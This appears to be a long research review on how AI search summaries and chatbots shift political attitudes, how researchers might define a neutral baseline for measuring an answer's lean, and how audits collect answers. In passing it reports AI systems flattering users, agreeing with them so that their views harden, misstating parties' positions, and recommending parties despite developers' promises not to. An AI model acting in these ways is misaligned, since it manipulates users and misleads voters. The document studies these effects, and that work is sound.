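The most informative experiment on AI summaries in search is by Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They recruited 2,004 US adults, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and showed each a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed 12 results in random order, of which four covered benefits, four covered harms and four were neutral. For each topic, OpenAI's GPT-4o had written two 100-word summaries of these results, one giving only the benefits and the other only the harms.

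About 400 people saw each of five versions of the page. The benefit summary appeared either at the top or in the middle of the results, as did the harm summary, and the control group saw no summary. Participants then rated the topic, their own intentions (such as whether they would drink raw milk) and a related policy, all on six-point scales. The table shows how far the summaries moved people towards their own side, compared with the control group:

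| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the topic | 0.38 points | 0.40 points |
| Personal intentions | 0.15 points (not significant) | 0.35 points |
| Policy support | 0.06 points (not significant) | 0.34 points |

The summaries had small effects on attitudes, measured in standard deviations (*d* = 0.25 for the benefit summary and *d* = −0.27 for the harm summary). When Xu and colleagues compared the two summaries' effects directly, the difference was not significant for any outcome (for policy support, *p* = 0.097). The gap in the table between their effects on policy support could therefore be due to chance. The experiment gives clearer evidence that harm summaries affect policy support than that they affect it more than benefit summaries do.

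Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than summaries in the middle, but placement made no significant difference to intentions or policy support. The published averages imply that benefit summaries moved attitudes by roughly 0.45 points at the top and 0.30 in the middle. For harm summaries, the figures are about 0.53 and 0.27, and only this difference between positions is significant on its own. Summaries in the middle of the page still had some influence.

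Benefit summaries had more effect on the attitudes and intentions of people who said they knew little about the topic, and of people who trusted AI. Ranked lists similarly had more effect on people who knew little about the candidates. Harm summaries had more effect on intentions and policy support among people who trusted AI. These patterns are limited evidence because participants reported their knowledge and trust after seeing the results page. Reading a persuasive summary may have made them feel more familiar with the topic or report more trust in AI.

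The control group makes this a good test of adding a one-sided summary to a balanced list. The summaries contained no facts that were missing from the results, and people spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one. Still, people who saw the benefit summary could read the case for raw milk twice and the case against it once. Another group could have seen the four benefit results at the top of the list, which would have shown how much a ranking with the same slant changes opinions. Without that group, the experiment can't separate the effect of the slant from the effect of the summary format.

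The participants also couldn't open any of the results, and the links were fictitious, so they couldn't check a summary against its sources. Some people do this on a real page, though most participants in the snippet experiment didn't open anything even when they could. The benefit and harm groups differed by about half a standard deviation, somewhat less than the 0.70 between Bink and colleagues' groups. Bink and colleagues had excluded people with strong views, so one would expect a larger effect in their experiment.

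### Answers that flatter or agree with the reader

A chatbot's answer can also influence people through its tone. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment from August 2026 on ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Participants received information for or against the system, in a neutral or highly flattering tone. The side the information favoured strongly affected their attitudes, and flattery had a smaller but significant effect of its own. People who had come across ranked-choice voting before were less affected by both.

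Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a question that might appear on a ballot. It mainly compares answers that lean in opposite directions, so, as with the snippets, the gap between groups overstates how far one answer moves people from a neutral position. No group read a ranked list. The effect of flattery complicates comparisons between two answer engines, because one could influence users more than the other through how it addresses them, even if the political content is identical.

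Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested chat systems that took the user's side or the opposite one. They first asked participants for their views on universal health care, student debt or funding for sanctuary cities. Participants then searched with a GPT-4 system that could draw only on a fixed set of documents. For the one-sided versions, the researchers removed the documents favouring one side and instructed the model to favour the other. The analysis covers 223 people.

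People who used a system that agreed with them moved an average of 0.27 points further towards their existing view on a six-point scale, compared with 0.00 for a neutral system and 0.08 for one that disagreed. The opposing system therefore did not move people's average opinion towards the view it presented, but it did affect what they wrote. In short essays after the search, the balance of sentences still favoured people's original views, by 16 percentage points with the opposing system, 35 with the neutral one and 52 with the one that agreed.

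The results may differ from those on the health topics because people already had opinions on these issues and the questionnaire offered no neutral option. They could adopt arguments from an opposing answer without giving up their position. The comparison with the neutral system is less reliable because its 75 users came from the study's earlier experiment and were not randomly assigned alongside the others. The difference in attitude change between the agreeing and neutral systems was also only marginally significant (*p* = 0.053).

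Users rated the opposing system as more biased against their views than the neutral one, but they didn't rate the agreeing system as significantly more biased in their favour. Because people were better at spotting a lean against their views, asking them whether an answer seemed fair is a poor way to measure its lean.

### Trust in AI search

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested whether readers discount an answer because a machine wrote it. They used the text of Google's AI answers to nine questions, including whether gun control reduces crime and whether immigrants take jobs. They tested 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024, when Google's AI answers were still opt-in. One group saw the text as an AI answer, while another saw the same text laid out as a featured snippet and was told that AI had not created it.

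The answer presented as conventional scored 0.043 points higher for trust on a seven-point scale. Reshuffling who had been in which group changed whether this tiny difference was statistically significant. People were also slightly more willing to share the answer presented as conventional, by 0.141 points. An AI label seems to give readers very little protection against slanted text.

The group that Li and Aral call "traditional search" saw one written answer with a different label, not a ranked list. The experiment holds wording and lean constant, as a test of the format effect should, but it changes only the label and the design of the box. Participants rated the response, but the experiment didn't measure whether it changed their views on gun control or immigration, and a person can find an answer trustworthy without changing their mind.

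Adding links to an AI answer raised trust by 0.091 points, with no detectable difference between answers whose links were all sound and those with faulty links. This was a mild test of bad citations, since the faulty version usually had one broken, irrelevant or invented link among several. For two of the nine questions, the researchers left the links unchanged because Google's originals already included invented ones. Still, the result suggests that citations can make an answer more credible to people who haven't checked them. When the researchers highlighted uncertain statements, trust fell by 0.157 points, more than three times the effect of the AI label.

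It is unclear whether people who trust AI are easier to influence. In the experiment on health summaries, higher trust generally went with larger effects. In the ranked-choice voting experiment, prior trust in AI weakened the effect of biased information, while belief in the "machine heuristic", roughly the idea that machines are more objective than people, strengthened it. Timing may partly explain the conflict, because Xu and colleagues asked about trust after people had read the summary. "Trust in AI" may also mean different things, such as liking the technology in general or being willing to accept what it says about politics. Until researchers settle this, surveys of trust are a poor way to predict who will change their minds.

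### What people learn from chatbots

An answer can change people's opinions by informing them or by slanting what they read. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined both effects in trials with 2,858 people in the UK. In the main trial, 1,147 participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of these topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or an ordinary search engine, and rated the statements again.

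Researching the statements increased belief in the true ones and reduced belief in the false ones by almost the same amount with either tool. The estimated difference between the tools was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. That interval covers the whole range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible, so the result is consistent with no difference but doesn't rule out a small one. Chatbot users finished a little sooner, in 17.9 minutes on average compared with 19.8.

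After researching a topic, people also agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones, a shift of 0.23 in the statistical model. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was again 0.02, which suggests that both moved opinions about equally. But the interval ran from −0.12 to 0.16, which is wide relative to the shift, so either tool could still have a moderate advantage.

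This is the largest direct comparison of chatbots with search among these studies, but it does not establish that the format makes no difference. Participants found their own material, and nobody matched the content of the chatbots' answers to that of the search results. If the chatbots' answers were less slanted than the web pages but more persuasive, the two tools could still have had the same overall effect. The chatbots also mostly lacked the web search that newer ones have, as Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge, so they were not answer engines in the full sense.

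In a further trial with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to persuade users or to support their existing beliefs. Neither instruction changed the results compared with the ordinary model. Flattery did have an effect in the ranked-choice voting experiment, but that experiment concerned a little-known voting system, while this trial concerned familiar national issues. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the researchers' own institute, the UK AI Security Institute, warns that models are becoming more persuasive and that results may differ for newer ones.

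In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found a similar pattern in two nationally representative US experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than those with no outside help. They didn't learn substantially more than those who used Google, but they understood the material better.

One trial came closer to giving both groups the same facts. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, a chatbot with access to California's official voter guide for the November 2024 ballot measures, and randomly assigned Californian voters to use either BallotBot or a conventional digital guide. BallotBot users became better at answering detailed questions, less overconfident and more engaged with political information. This suggests that a chatbot can make the same sort of material easier to learn from. The trial doesn't show that a chatbot would make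 slanted material more persuasive, and it compared the chatbot with a digital voter guide rather than a ranked list of competing pages.

### Evidence on the format effect

The other experiment in *Generative Echo Chamber?* comes closest to a direct test. Sharma and colleagues randomly assigned 115 people to a conventional list of search results, a chat system, or a chat system with links to its sources. For each topic, all three drew on the same 47 documents: 18 supporting, 20 opposing and 9 neutral. After searching, people had moved towards their existing views by an average of 0.03 points with the list and 0.08 with chat, and away from them by 0.08 with chat and links. The differences were not significant (*p* = 0.60).

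This is useful but limited evidence against a large format effect. With 40 people using the list and 75 using chat, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.55 standard deviations or more, roughly twice the effect of the AI summaries on attitudes to health topics. The material was also balanced in both formats, so the experiment couldn't test whether a written answer makes one-sided material more persuasive.

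Chat did make people's questions more one-sided. On average, the share of their queries that favoured their own view exceeded the share that opposed it by 15 to 16 percentage points with chat, but by only 1.5 points with the list. Chat users also showed a stronger preference for a new article that agreed with them over one that didn't. In ordinary use, one-sided questions may bring back one-sided pages, so the format could also affect how slanted the information is. An experiment that gives everyone the same material would miss this effect, so researchers need to measure it separately by recording what people ask each system and what they get back.

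Two experiments address related questions. *First Impressions* (2026) compares AI summaries with the user reviews they summarise, including cases where the two conflict, and varies which one people see first. Its subject is shopping, but the same design applied to an AI Overview and its source pages would come close to a test of format. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026) examines how search results and AI-generated podcasts together affect attitudes on controversial topics, rather than whether one persuades more than the other. A short search of recent preprints found no 2026 experiment that directly compares a written answer with a ranked list that leans the same way, though one may exist.

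The size and direction of the format effect are still unknown. One-sided rankings have moved people by a Cohen's *d* of roughly 0.2 to 0.6, and a single one-sided box, summary or voice answer by roughly 0.25 to 0.4. The studies used different people, topics and ways of calculating *d*, so these ranges can't show which format is stronger, but they give some reason to doubt that a short written answer is many times more persuasive than a list with the same lean.

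## Choosing a baseline answer to compare with

The researchers in those experiments built their own comparisons: a list in an even order, a page without a summary, and a chat system with balanced documents. Someone studying a real answer engine has no ready-made comparison. An AI Overview on a disputed question is a single text, so anyone who calls it slanted has to say what an unslanted answer would look like.

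A baseline is easier to choose for ranked lists because researchers can rearrange them. Epstein and Robertson's control list, for example, held the same pages as their biased ones. A written answer has no fixed parts to rearrange, and the system could have written many different answers. A list can also cover a dispute with ten partisan pages from different sides, whereas a written answer has to cover it in one voice and perhaps 200 words.

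Take the question "Should the voting age be lowered to 16?", asked in a country where people vote from 18. Suppose an answer engine replies with ten sentences of argument, six for lowering the age and four for keeping it. One crude measure of lean is

lean = share of argument for lowering in the answer − share for lowering in the baseline

The table applies it with five baselines. All the figures are invented.

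| Baseline | Share for lowering in the baseline | Lean of the answer (60% for lowering) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked results the answer displaced | 70% | 10 points towards keeping 18 |
| Equal space for each side | 50% | 10 points towards lowering |
| Public support | 35% | 25 points towards lowering |
| Party support, by seats in parliament | 60% | None |
| Expert opinion | 75% | 15 points towards keeping 18 |

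The same ten sentences are neutral if the baseline is party support, slanted towards reform if it is the polls, and slanted against reform if it is expert opinion. A more refined way of scoring the text would change the numbers, but it would still require a baseline to subtract.

### No information, or the results the answer displaced

The simplest baseline is no answer at all. One group reads the AI-written answer and another reads nothing on the subject, so researchers don't have to decide what a fair text would contain. This baseline suits the question of whether an answer changes opinions at all. It can't be used to measure the lean of the text itself, because a blank page has no share of argument to subtract from the answer's, so it has no row in the table.

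This baseline does not separate the effect of the answer from the effect of information in general. In the British trials by Luettgau and colleagues, ordinary search moved opinions to the left about as far as chatbots did, but someone who looked only at the chatbot users might conclude that the shift was particular to chatbots.

The natural baseline for a study of what AI summaries have changed is the ranked results that people would otherwise have read. Researchers can use a copy of the list from the same time and place, without having to decide what a fair answer would be. But if the list is slanted, the study will measure zero influence from an answer that reproduces the slant.

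The list's own lean also depends on how much attention each result gets. Suppose the voting-age query returns three results, whose arguments are 90%, 60% and 35% for lowering. If half of all reading goes to the top result, 30% to the next and 20% to the last, the baseline is

0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 35 = 70%

With equal attention to each result, the baseline would be about 62%, and the answer's lean would shrink from 10 points to 2. A researcher therefore has to set the attention weights beforehand, preferably from click data. It is also unclear what a chatbot replaces, because some of its users would otherwise have searched, while others would have asked a friend or not looked for an answer at all.

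### Equal space for each side

Anyone can check whether both sides get equal space by counting, without a poll or a panel of experts. This baseline suits yes-or-no ballot measures particularly well because voters have two options, which the law treats alike. If an answer engine gave the Yes campaign twice as much space as the No campaign, that would need justification, whatever the polls showed.

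Many disputes have more than two positions, though, so an answer can divide its space equally in more than one way. On the voting age, for example, some people would keep the current rule, while others would lower the age to 17, to 16 for all elections, or to 16 for local elections only. If an answer gives these four positions equal space, three-quarters of it supports reform. If it gives equal space to change and no change, the three reforms share half of it.

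An answer can also give both sides equal length and still treat them unequally. It might introduce one side's points with "research has found" and the other's with "critics claim". *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which describes editorial standards drawn from interviews with senior experts, lists such asymmetric attribution among the subtler failures of neutrality. Another is false equivalence, which means presenting a weakly supported claim as equal to a strongly supported one. Giving both sides equal space does not prevent false equivalence and may encourage it.

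### Space in proportion to support

Under a proportional baseline, each view gets space according to its support, so a tiny group doesn't get half of every answer. If 2% of the public wanted to abolish elections, few people would expect an answer about electoral reform to give that view equal space. This baseline is suited to measuring whether an answer gives readers an accurate picture of where the public or the parties stand.

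A baseline built on public or party support depends on whose support counts. A poll of registered voters on the voting age leaves out 16- and 17-year-olds, the people a change would affect most. Party support can mean votes, seats or the number of parties in favour, and new parties do badly on the first two. Using public opinion to judge answers that may influence it is also circular. If slanted answers moved the polls, the baseline would move with them, and the same answers would begin to look neutral.

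*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used a definition of this kind. The study had language models rate the neutrality of articles from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. The definition followed Wikipedia's own rule and required a neutral article to present all significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally", among other things. When the study repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles without the definition, the verdicts hardly changed.

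The study reasonably takes this as evidence that its definition didn't favour Wikipedia. The result may also mean that the models learned a notion of neutrality in training and apply it whatever definition they are given. In that case, the scores aren't based on quite the same baseline that the study names.

### Space in proportion to evidence

An evidence baseline suits studies of whether an answer misleads people about facts. It is the only baseline here that penalises an answer for giving a falsehood space in proportion to its popularity. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that information quality may differ between political viewpoints, so a system that must represent them all equally may have to include lower-quality material.

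This baseline suits only part of the voting-age question. Evidence can show whether 16-year-olds turn out when they are allowed to vote and whether they know less about politics than 18-year-olds, but not how much knowledge a person ought to have before voting. The 75% in the table might come from a survey of researchers who study young voters, and people may choose that field partly because they want young people to take part in politics. Their support for reform would then reflect their values as well as their findings.

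The baseline is safer to apply one claim at a time. A researcher lists the factual claims in an answer, checks whether each is stated with as much certainty as the evidence supports, and uses a different baseline for the answer's closing judgement about what the law should be.

### What readers on both sides approve of

Researchers can find a fair answer by asking people who disagree on an issue how much they approve of each candidate answer, rather than deriving one from polls or evidence. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define neutrality this way in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Let *s*₁(*y*) be the average approval of answer *y* among people on one side, and *s*₂(*y*) the average on the other. An answer lies on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer, which they call the point of maximum equal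 approval, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap, |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|.

They tested it on 20 American issues with 7,434 participants. Each participant rated four AI responses without knowing which model had written them. For every question, five models gave their default response. GPT also wrote the case for each side, and a balanced response with a short paragraph from each side and a sentence acknowledging the trade-offs. The table gives average approval for some of these responses, on a scale from 0 to 1.

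| Response | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Grok's row shows why the definition includes the frontier. Liberals and conservatives approved of Grok's responses almost equally, with a gap of only 0.01, but their approval was relatively low. Conservatives liked GPT's default response just as much, and liberals liked it a good deal more. The balanced response came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and each side's approval of it was less than 10% lower than its approval of a response arguing its own case.

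The definition divides people by their position on each issue, so it doesn't require every dispute to run from left to right. Opinions on the death penalty and labour unions, for example, had little to do with the main liberal-conservative divide. A researcher studying the voting age would compare people who favour 16 with people who favour 18, whatever their party.

This baseline is useful for asking whether people who disagree could trust the same source. It can't show that an answer is true or complete, since readers may approve of an error they find comfortable and can't object to an omission they don't know about. Some readers also reject balance itself. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced response than for one arguing their side. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin". The participants were all Americans from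 an online panel. The balanced responses also differed from the defaults in structure, so part of their success may come from a tidy format.

A related approach is to ask readers which side an answer favours. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the prompt produced answers that more of them trusted. Readers can see an answer as neutral and still disapprove of it. As Stray and colleagues note, a refusal to answer may favour neither side and satisfy nobody.

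### Mirror-image pairs

Researchers can test for unequal treatment without defining a neutral answer. A researcher asks an AI system for the best case for lowering the voting age to 16, then for the best case for keeping it at 18, and compares the two replies. If one is a detailed essay and the other is a few grudging lines, the treatment is unequal, whether the ideal answer would have been 35%, 50% or 75% in favour. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of this kind, which compares the replies for depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

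Mirror-image symmetry can test whether campaigners on both sides would get equally good help. It is a much weaker test of how a system answers a voter who asks a neutral question. A system could write equally good essays on request for and against lowering the voting age, and still tell everyone who asks "Should the voting age be lowered?" that it should.

Finding the mirror image can also be difficult. The opposite of lowering the voting age might be keeping it at 18 or raising it to 20. Keeping it at 18 compares a reform with the status quo, while raising it to 20 compares two reforms, one of which may have hardly any literature behind it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses a related design with five versions of a question per topic, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A critic writing for the National Education Policy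 Center objects that adding bias to a question changes the question, so unbiased answers to the two extremes needn't be similar. The objection applies to any pair of questions with different factual assumptions.

An answer can also pass a test of neutrality by saying nothing of substance. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes two forms of this: short, generic encyclopedia prose, and long lists of facts about both sides that end by noting that the matter "remains a significant debate". The paper therefore scores helpfulness as well as neutrality. Its preferred answer ends with a meaningful assessment, which some readers would regard as taking sides.

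Researchers can also hold the question constant and change who appears to be asking. Fisher and colleagues call it uniform neutrality when a system gives roughly the same response whoever asks. They write this as *M*(*x* | *K*) ≈ *M*(*x* | *L*), where *M* is the system, *x* is the question, and *K* and *L* are different data about the user. An engine could meet this condition and still favour one side, for example by telling everyone to support votes at 16.

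### Voting advice, where the baseline is explicit

Voting advice applications had to choose a baseline long before chatbots existed. These websites ask people about policies and rank the parties by how closely they agree with the user's answers. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, run by the Federal Agency for Civic Education, used 38 statements for the 2025 federal election. The parties supplied their official answers, and users could give extra weight to the statements that mattered most to them. People can see both the statements and the scoring formula, even if they dispute the choice of either.

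Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested how closely a general chatbot model reproduces this kind of advice. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy views of 6,022 Germans who had voted in that election and told it to recommend a party to each. The data covered taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy. Respondents had placed themselves on an 11-point scale for each issue and rated its importance from 1 to 5. As a baseline, the researchers used a proximity model, which recommends the party *j* with the highest score on

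congruence with party *j* = −Σ *w*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢⱼ|

where *x*ᵢ is the voter's position on issue *i*, *z*ᵢⱼ is the party's position according to a survey of political scientists, and *w*ᵢ is the importance the voter gave the issue. A perfect match scores 0, and disagreement makes the score more negative.

Gemini's recommendation matched the proximity model's for just under 70% of respondents. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of respondents, compared with 19% under the model, and the left-wing party Die Linke to fewer than 2%, compared with 5%. Most of the additional AfD recommendations went to people whom the model matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, so in these cases Gemini usually recommended a different party from the same political camp.

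The result doesn't show that Gemini favours the AfD in any deeper sense. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the party may be more prominent in the training data, that Gemini may place the parties differently from the experts, or that it may not follow the proximity rule. The choice of rule can change the recommendation. Suppose a voter is at 9 on immigration with importance 5, and at 5 on taxes and 7 on climate with importance 2 each. Party A stands at 10, 3 and 10 on the three issues, and Party B at 7, 5 and 7. Party A scores −(5×1 + 2×2 + 2×3) = −15 and Party B scores −(5×2) = −10. An adviser using the proximity rule would therefore recommend B, while one who looked only at her most important issue would recommend A, even if neither adviser preferred either party.

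The same advice looks rather good when compared with how people actually voted. On the three issues, just over half of the respondents were closer to their recommended party than to the one they chose, and about 12% were further away. Gemini couldn't have beaten the proximity model on this measure, because the model picks the party with the highest score by definition. The comparison also leaves out most political issues and the reasons other than policy that people have for voting. The voting data may be inaccurate too, since just under 15% of respondents reported voting for the AfD, whose official share was 20.8%.

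Before that election, the German chatbot Wahl.Chat offered neutral answers based on the parties' manifestos, and another, WAHLWEISE, advertised a nonpartisan AI with no opinion of its own. Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, asked both chatbots where five parties stood on the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements and compared the replies with the parties' official answers. Wahl.Chat differed from the official answers in 25% of cases and WAHLWEISE in 54%. In one reply, WAHLWEISE cast doubt on the Social Democrats' support for military aid to Ukraine, which the party had stated in both its manifesto and its Wahl-O-Mat answers.

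Wahl.Chat departed from the parties' positions in 25% of cases, but it gave the opposite position in only 5.5%. The rest involved a neutral reply in place of a clear one, or the reverse. For WAHLWEISE, the researchers counted refusals and replies that cited missing context as neutral, so some of its 54% departure rate comes from missing answers rather than wrong ones. WAHLWEISE also tended to describe parties as neutral when the question offered that option, and as opposed when asked only whether they agreed.

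Wahl.Chat made the most errors about the Greens (32%) and the fewest about the AfD (21%), but these error rates don't measure lean, because an error can make a party look either closer to a voter or further away. To find a lean, the researchers would have had to enter the mistaken positions into the matching formula and see which parties gained.

Dormuth and colleagues also asked three language models for their own views on the statements. On average, the models agreed with the Greens 79% of the time and with the AfD 28% of the time. This does not necessarily contradict the Gemini result, because the studies used different models, and a model's stated opinions can differ from its advice to someone with other opinions. There is also no obvious neutral value for agreement with parties. The seven parties disagree with one another to different degrees, so a set of opinions could agree equally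 with all of them only by accident.

### What developers say they aim for

An auditor can also use a company's promises as a baseline, testing its product against what the company says it should do. The three largest developers' promises overlap but imply different neutral answers.

Anthropic uses "even-handedness" to mean that Claude should treat opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis, use neutral terms where possible, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. This is close to mirror-image symmetry, with an exception for settled facts. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) repeats the aim and reports scores of 95% and 96% for two newer models on the company's own test. Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

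OpenAI (2025) discusses objectivity in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. It tells the models to describe significant views fairly and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidential support are two different baselines. In the invented voting-age example, reform would get 35% of the answer based on acceptance and 75% based on evidence, and the rule doesn't specify which baseline takes priority. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI adds the simpler promise to keep ChatGPT's responses "politically neutral".

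OpenAI's bias test is of limited use for answer engines because it leaves out behaviour tied to web search. Its developers also wrote example responses to illustrate the standard they had in mind, and OpenAI reports that even these don't score zero for bias. Comparing an answer's score with the examples' scores would therefore be more informative than comparing it with zero.

Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* says Gemini will give a balanced presentation of several points of view on divisive topics unless the user asks for a particular one. If someone requests arguments that the moon landing was fake, Gemini should explain that it wasn't and then give some of the popular arguments as context. So Google, too, puts factual accuracy before equal treatment of both sides. The page covers the Gemini app, and the same rules may not apply to AI Overviews.

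A product may not behave as its company promises. According to Atkinson and Saproza, OpenAI said before the 2024 US election that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, even when asked. The models they tried usually named a party when pressed.

### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no AI system can be politically neutral, for reasons they take largely from philosophy. The ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. The moderate views between left and right are also a political position, so they aren't neutral either. Nor is silence, because it favours whichever side is already stronger. An engine that declined to discuss the voting age, for example, would leave the existing law unchallenged. OpenAI similarly describes refusing to discuss a polarising topic as a form of agenda.

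They add that even if a system were neutral, nobody could confirm it, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. Neutrality is also technically difficult to achieve because models learn from text and human ratings that carry biases. Models also choose words partly by chance, so a model that was neutral on average could still produce slanted answers.

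These arguments rule out a perfectly neutral answer, which is a serious problem for a company that promises one but less of a problem for measurement. An answer can lean relative to a stated baseline regardless of anyone's intentions, and whether or not the baseline is neutral. Random variation is a reason to collect many answers and average them. Fisher and colleagues also allow that a narrower kind of neutrality, in which the justification for a rule doesn't rely on one conception of the good life, may be possible for people who accept the values behind it.

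Their own reply to the problem is approximation. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight techniques:

- A single response can refuse the question, avoid it by giving related information, present all reasonable viewpoints, or take a side and label its bias.
- A whole system can respond in the same way to every user, reflect each user's own bias, or publish its biases.
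- A market can offer many systems with different biases, so that people can compare them.

Each baseline has a drawback. Refusing to answer is safe and treats the sides alike but helps nobody. Presenting every reasonable viewpoint makes answers long and requires someone to decide which viewpoints are reasonable. Reflecting the user's bias looks the least neutral. Under that baseline, the agreeing chat system that Sharma and colleagues tested would count as behaving correctly, even though it seemed to move people further towards their existing views.

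The paper doesn't resolve a problem with the idea of approximating neutrality. To call one answer closer to neutral than another, we need a standard of neutrality, and the eight techniques imply different standards. A refusal and a long survey of opinion, for example, can't both be closest to the same standard. Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees works well once someone has chosen a baseline, but without one there may be no fact about which of two answers is more neutral.

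### When symmetry conflicts with accuracy

The most common complaint about balanced answers is that some questions don't have two respectable sides. The critic at the National Education Policy Center doesn't want both sides presented on flat-earth theory or Holocaust denial, and objects to any test that equates covering both sides with being unbiased. Fisher and colleagues call the problem "both-sidesism," in which a reader who sees a weak view beside a strong one, at equal length and in the same tone, may conclude that they are equally credible.

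One reply is to limit symmetry to questions of value. Stray and colleagues chose issues such as whether to support carbon taxes and excluded questions such as whether climate change is happening. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* goes further by sorting prompts into types, each with its own standard of neutrality. The types include purely factual questions, questions with a false premise, requests to argue one side, and "should" questions. This works for clear cases, but someone has to do the sorting, and partisans often disagree about whether a matter is settled.

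Another reply is that approval from both sides may protect accuracy by itself, since each side has a reason to object to falsehoods that help the other. Stray and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and haven't tested it. It seems plausible when the opponents of a false claim recognise that it's false. It would fail when both sides believe the same mistake, or when one side dislikes the correction.

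Much of the conflict between equal space and evidence disappears if answers can show balance in ways other than length. An answer on the voting age could give each side three sentences and also say that one side's claim about turnout has good evidence behind it and the other's doesn't. It would meet the standard of equal space and, on that claim, the standard of evidence. The two standards still conflict when the evidence is so one-sided that including three sentences for the weaker view would itself mislead. In those cases, a researcher has to choose between the standards and should tell readers which one they chose.

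### Naming a baseline and reporting the results

In the table, the same answer's measured lean ranges from 25 points in one direction to 15 in the other, depending on the baseline. A researcher who picks the baseline after seeing the answers can therefore reach almost any conclusion. The following procedure limits that choice.

1. **Name the main baseline before collecting answers.** It should follow from the question. A study of what AI Overviews changed needs the displaced results, a study of a ballot measure might use equal space, and a study of misinformation needs evidence. The plan should also fix the details, such as which poll, which experts or what weight each search result gets.
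2. **Include the baseline's own uncertainty.** If the answers' average share has a standard error of 2 points and the poll has one of 1.5, the standard error of the lean is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 points, assuming that the two errors are independent.
3. **Report the results under at least one other baseline,** ideally one that a critic would have chosen. Equal space and public support make a useful pair for the voting age because they are likely to disagree.
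4. **Say which conclusions survive the change.** In the invented example, an answer with nine sentences in ten for lowering the age would lean that way under all five baselines. The answer with six in ten has no direction that survives.

Comparing two systems often depends less on the choice of baseline than judging one system does. If a second engine gave reform 50% of its argument, the first engine's answer would be 10 points more favourable to reform under any shared baseline, because the baseline cancels out when we subtract one lean from the other. It doesn't cancel if we compare each engine with its own ranked results. Which engine is less biased still depends on the baseline, since the second is neutral by equal space and the first by party support.

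In the Gemini study, the model recommended the AfD unusually often by all three available comparisons, but the size of the excess varies. Its 29% rate is about 1.5 times the proximity model's figure, nearly twice the share of respondents who reported voting for the party, and 1.4 times the party's official result, though the respondents don't exactly match the electorate.

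## Collecting answers with test accounts

After choosing a baseline, a researcher has to collect answers to compare with it. The researcher's location and past searches may affect answers collected in their own browser, and a single answer can't show whether someone else would have received the same one. Audits of ranked search dealt with both problems by using sock puppets, which are test accounts or automated browsers that pose as users with chosen traits. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, lists sock puppets alongside direct scrapes, which collect results without posing as any particular user, and crowdsourced audits, which collect what real people see.

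### Matched accounts and a twin

In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues set out the design that later audits have adapted. To test whether Google tailored results to a user's gender, for example, they created three accounts that were identical except for the registered gender (male, female or other). A fourth account was a copy of the female one. They ran the same 120 searches from all four accounts every day for 30 days.

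The copy, or twin, is there to measure noise. It is identical to the original account and runs the same search at the same moment, so the trait can't explain any difference between their results. The size of that difference is the noise floor, and only differences above it are evidence that the trait matters.

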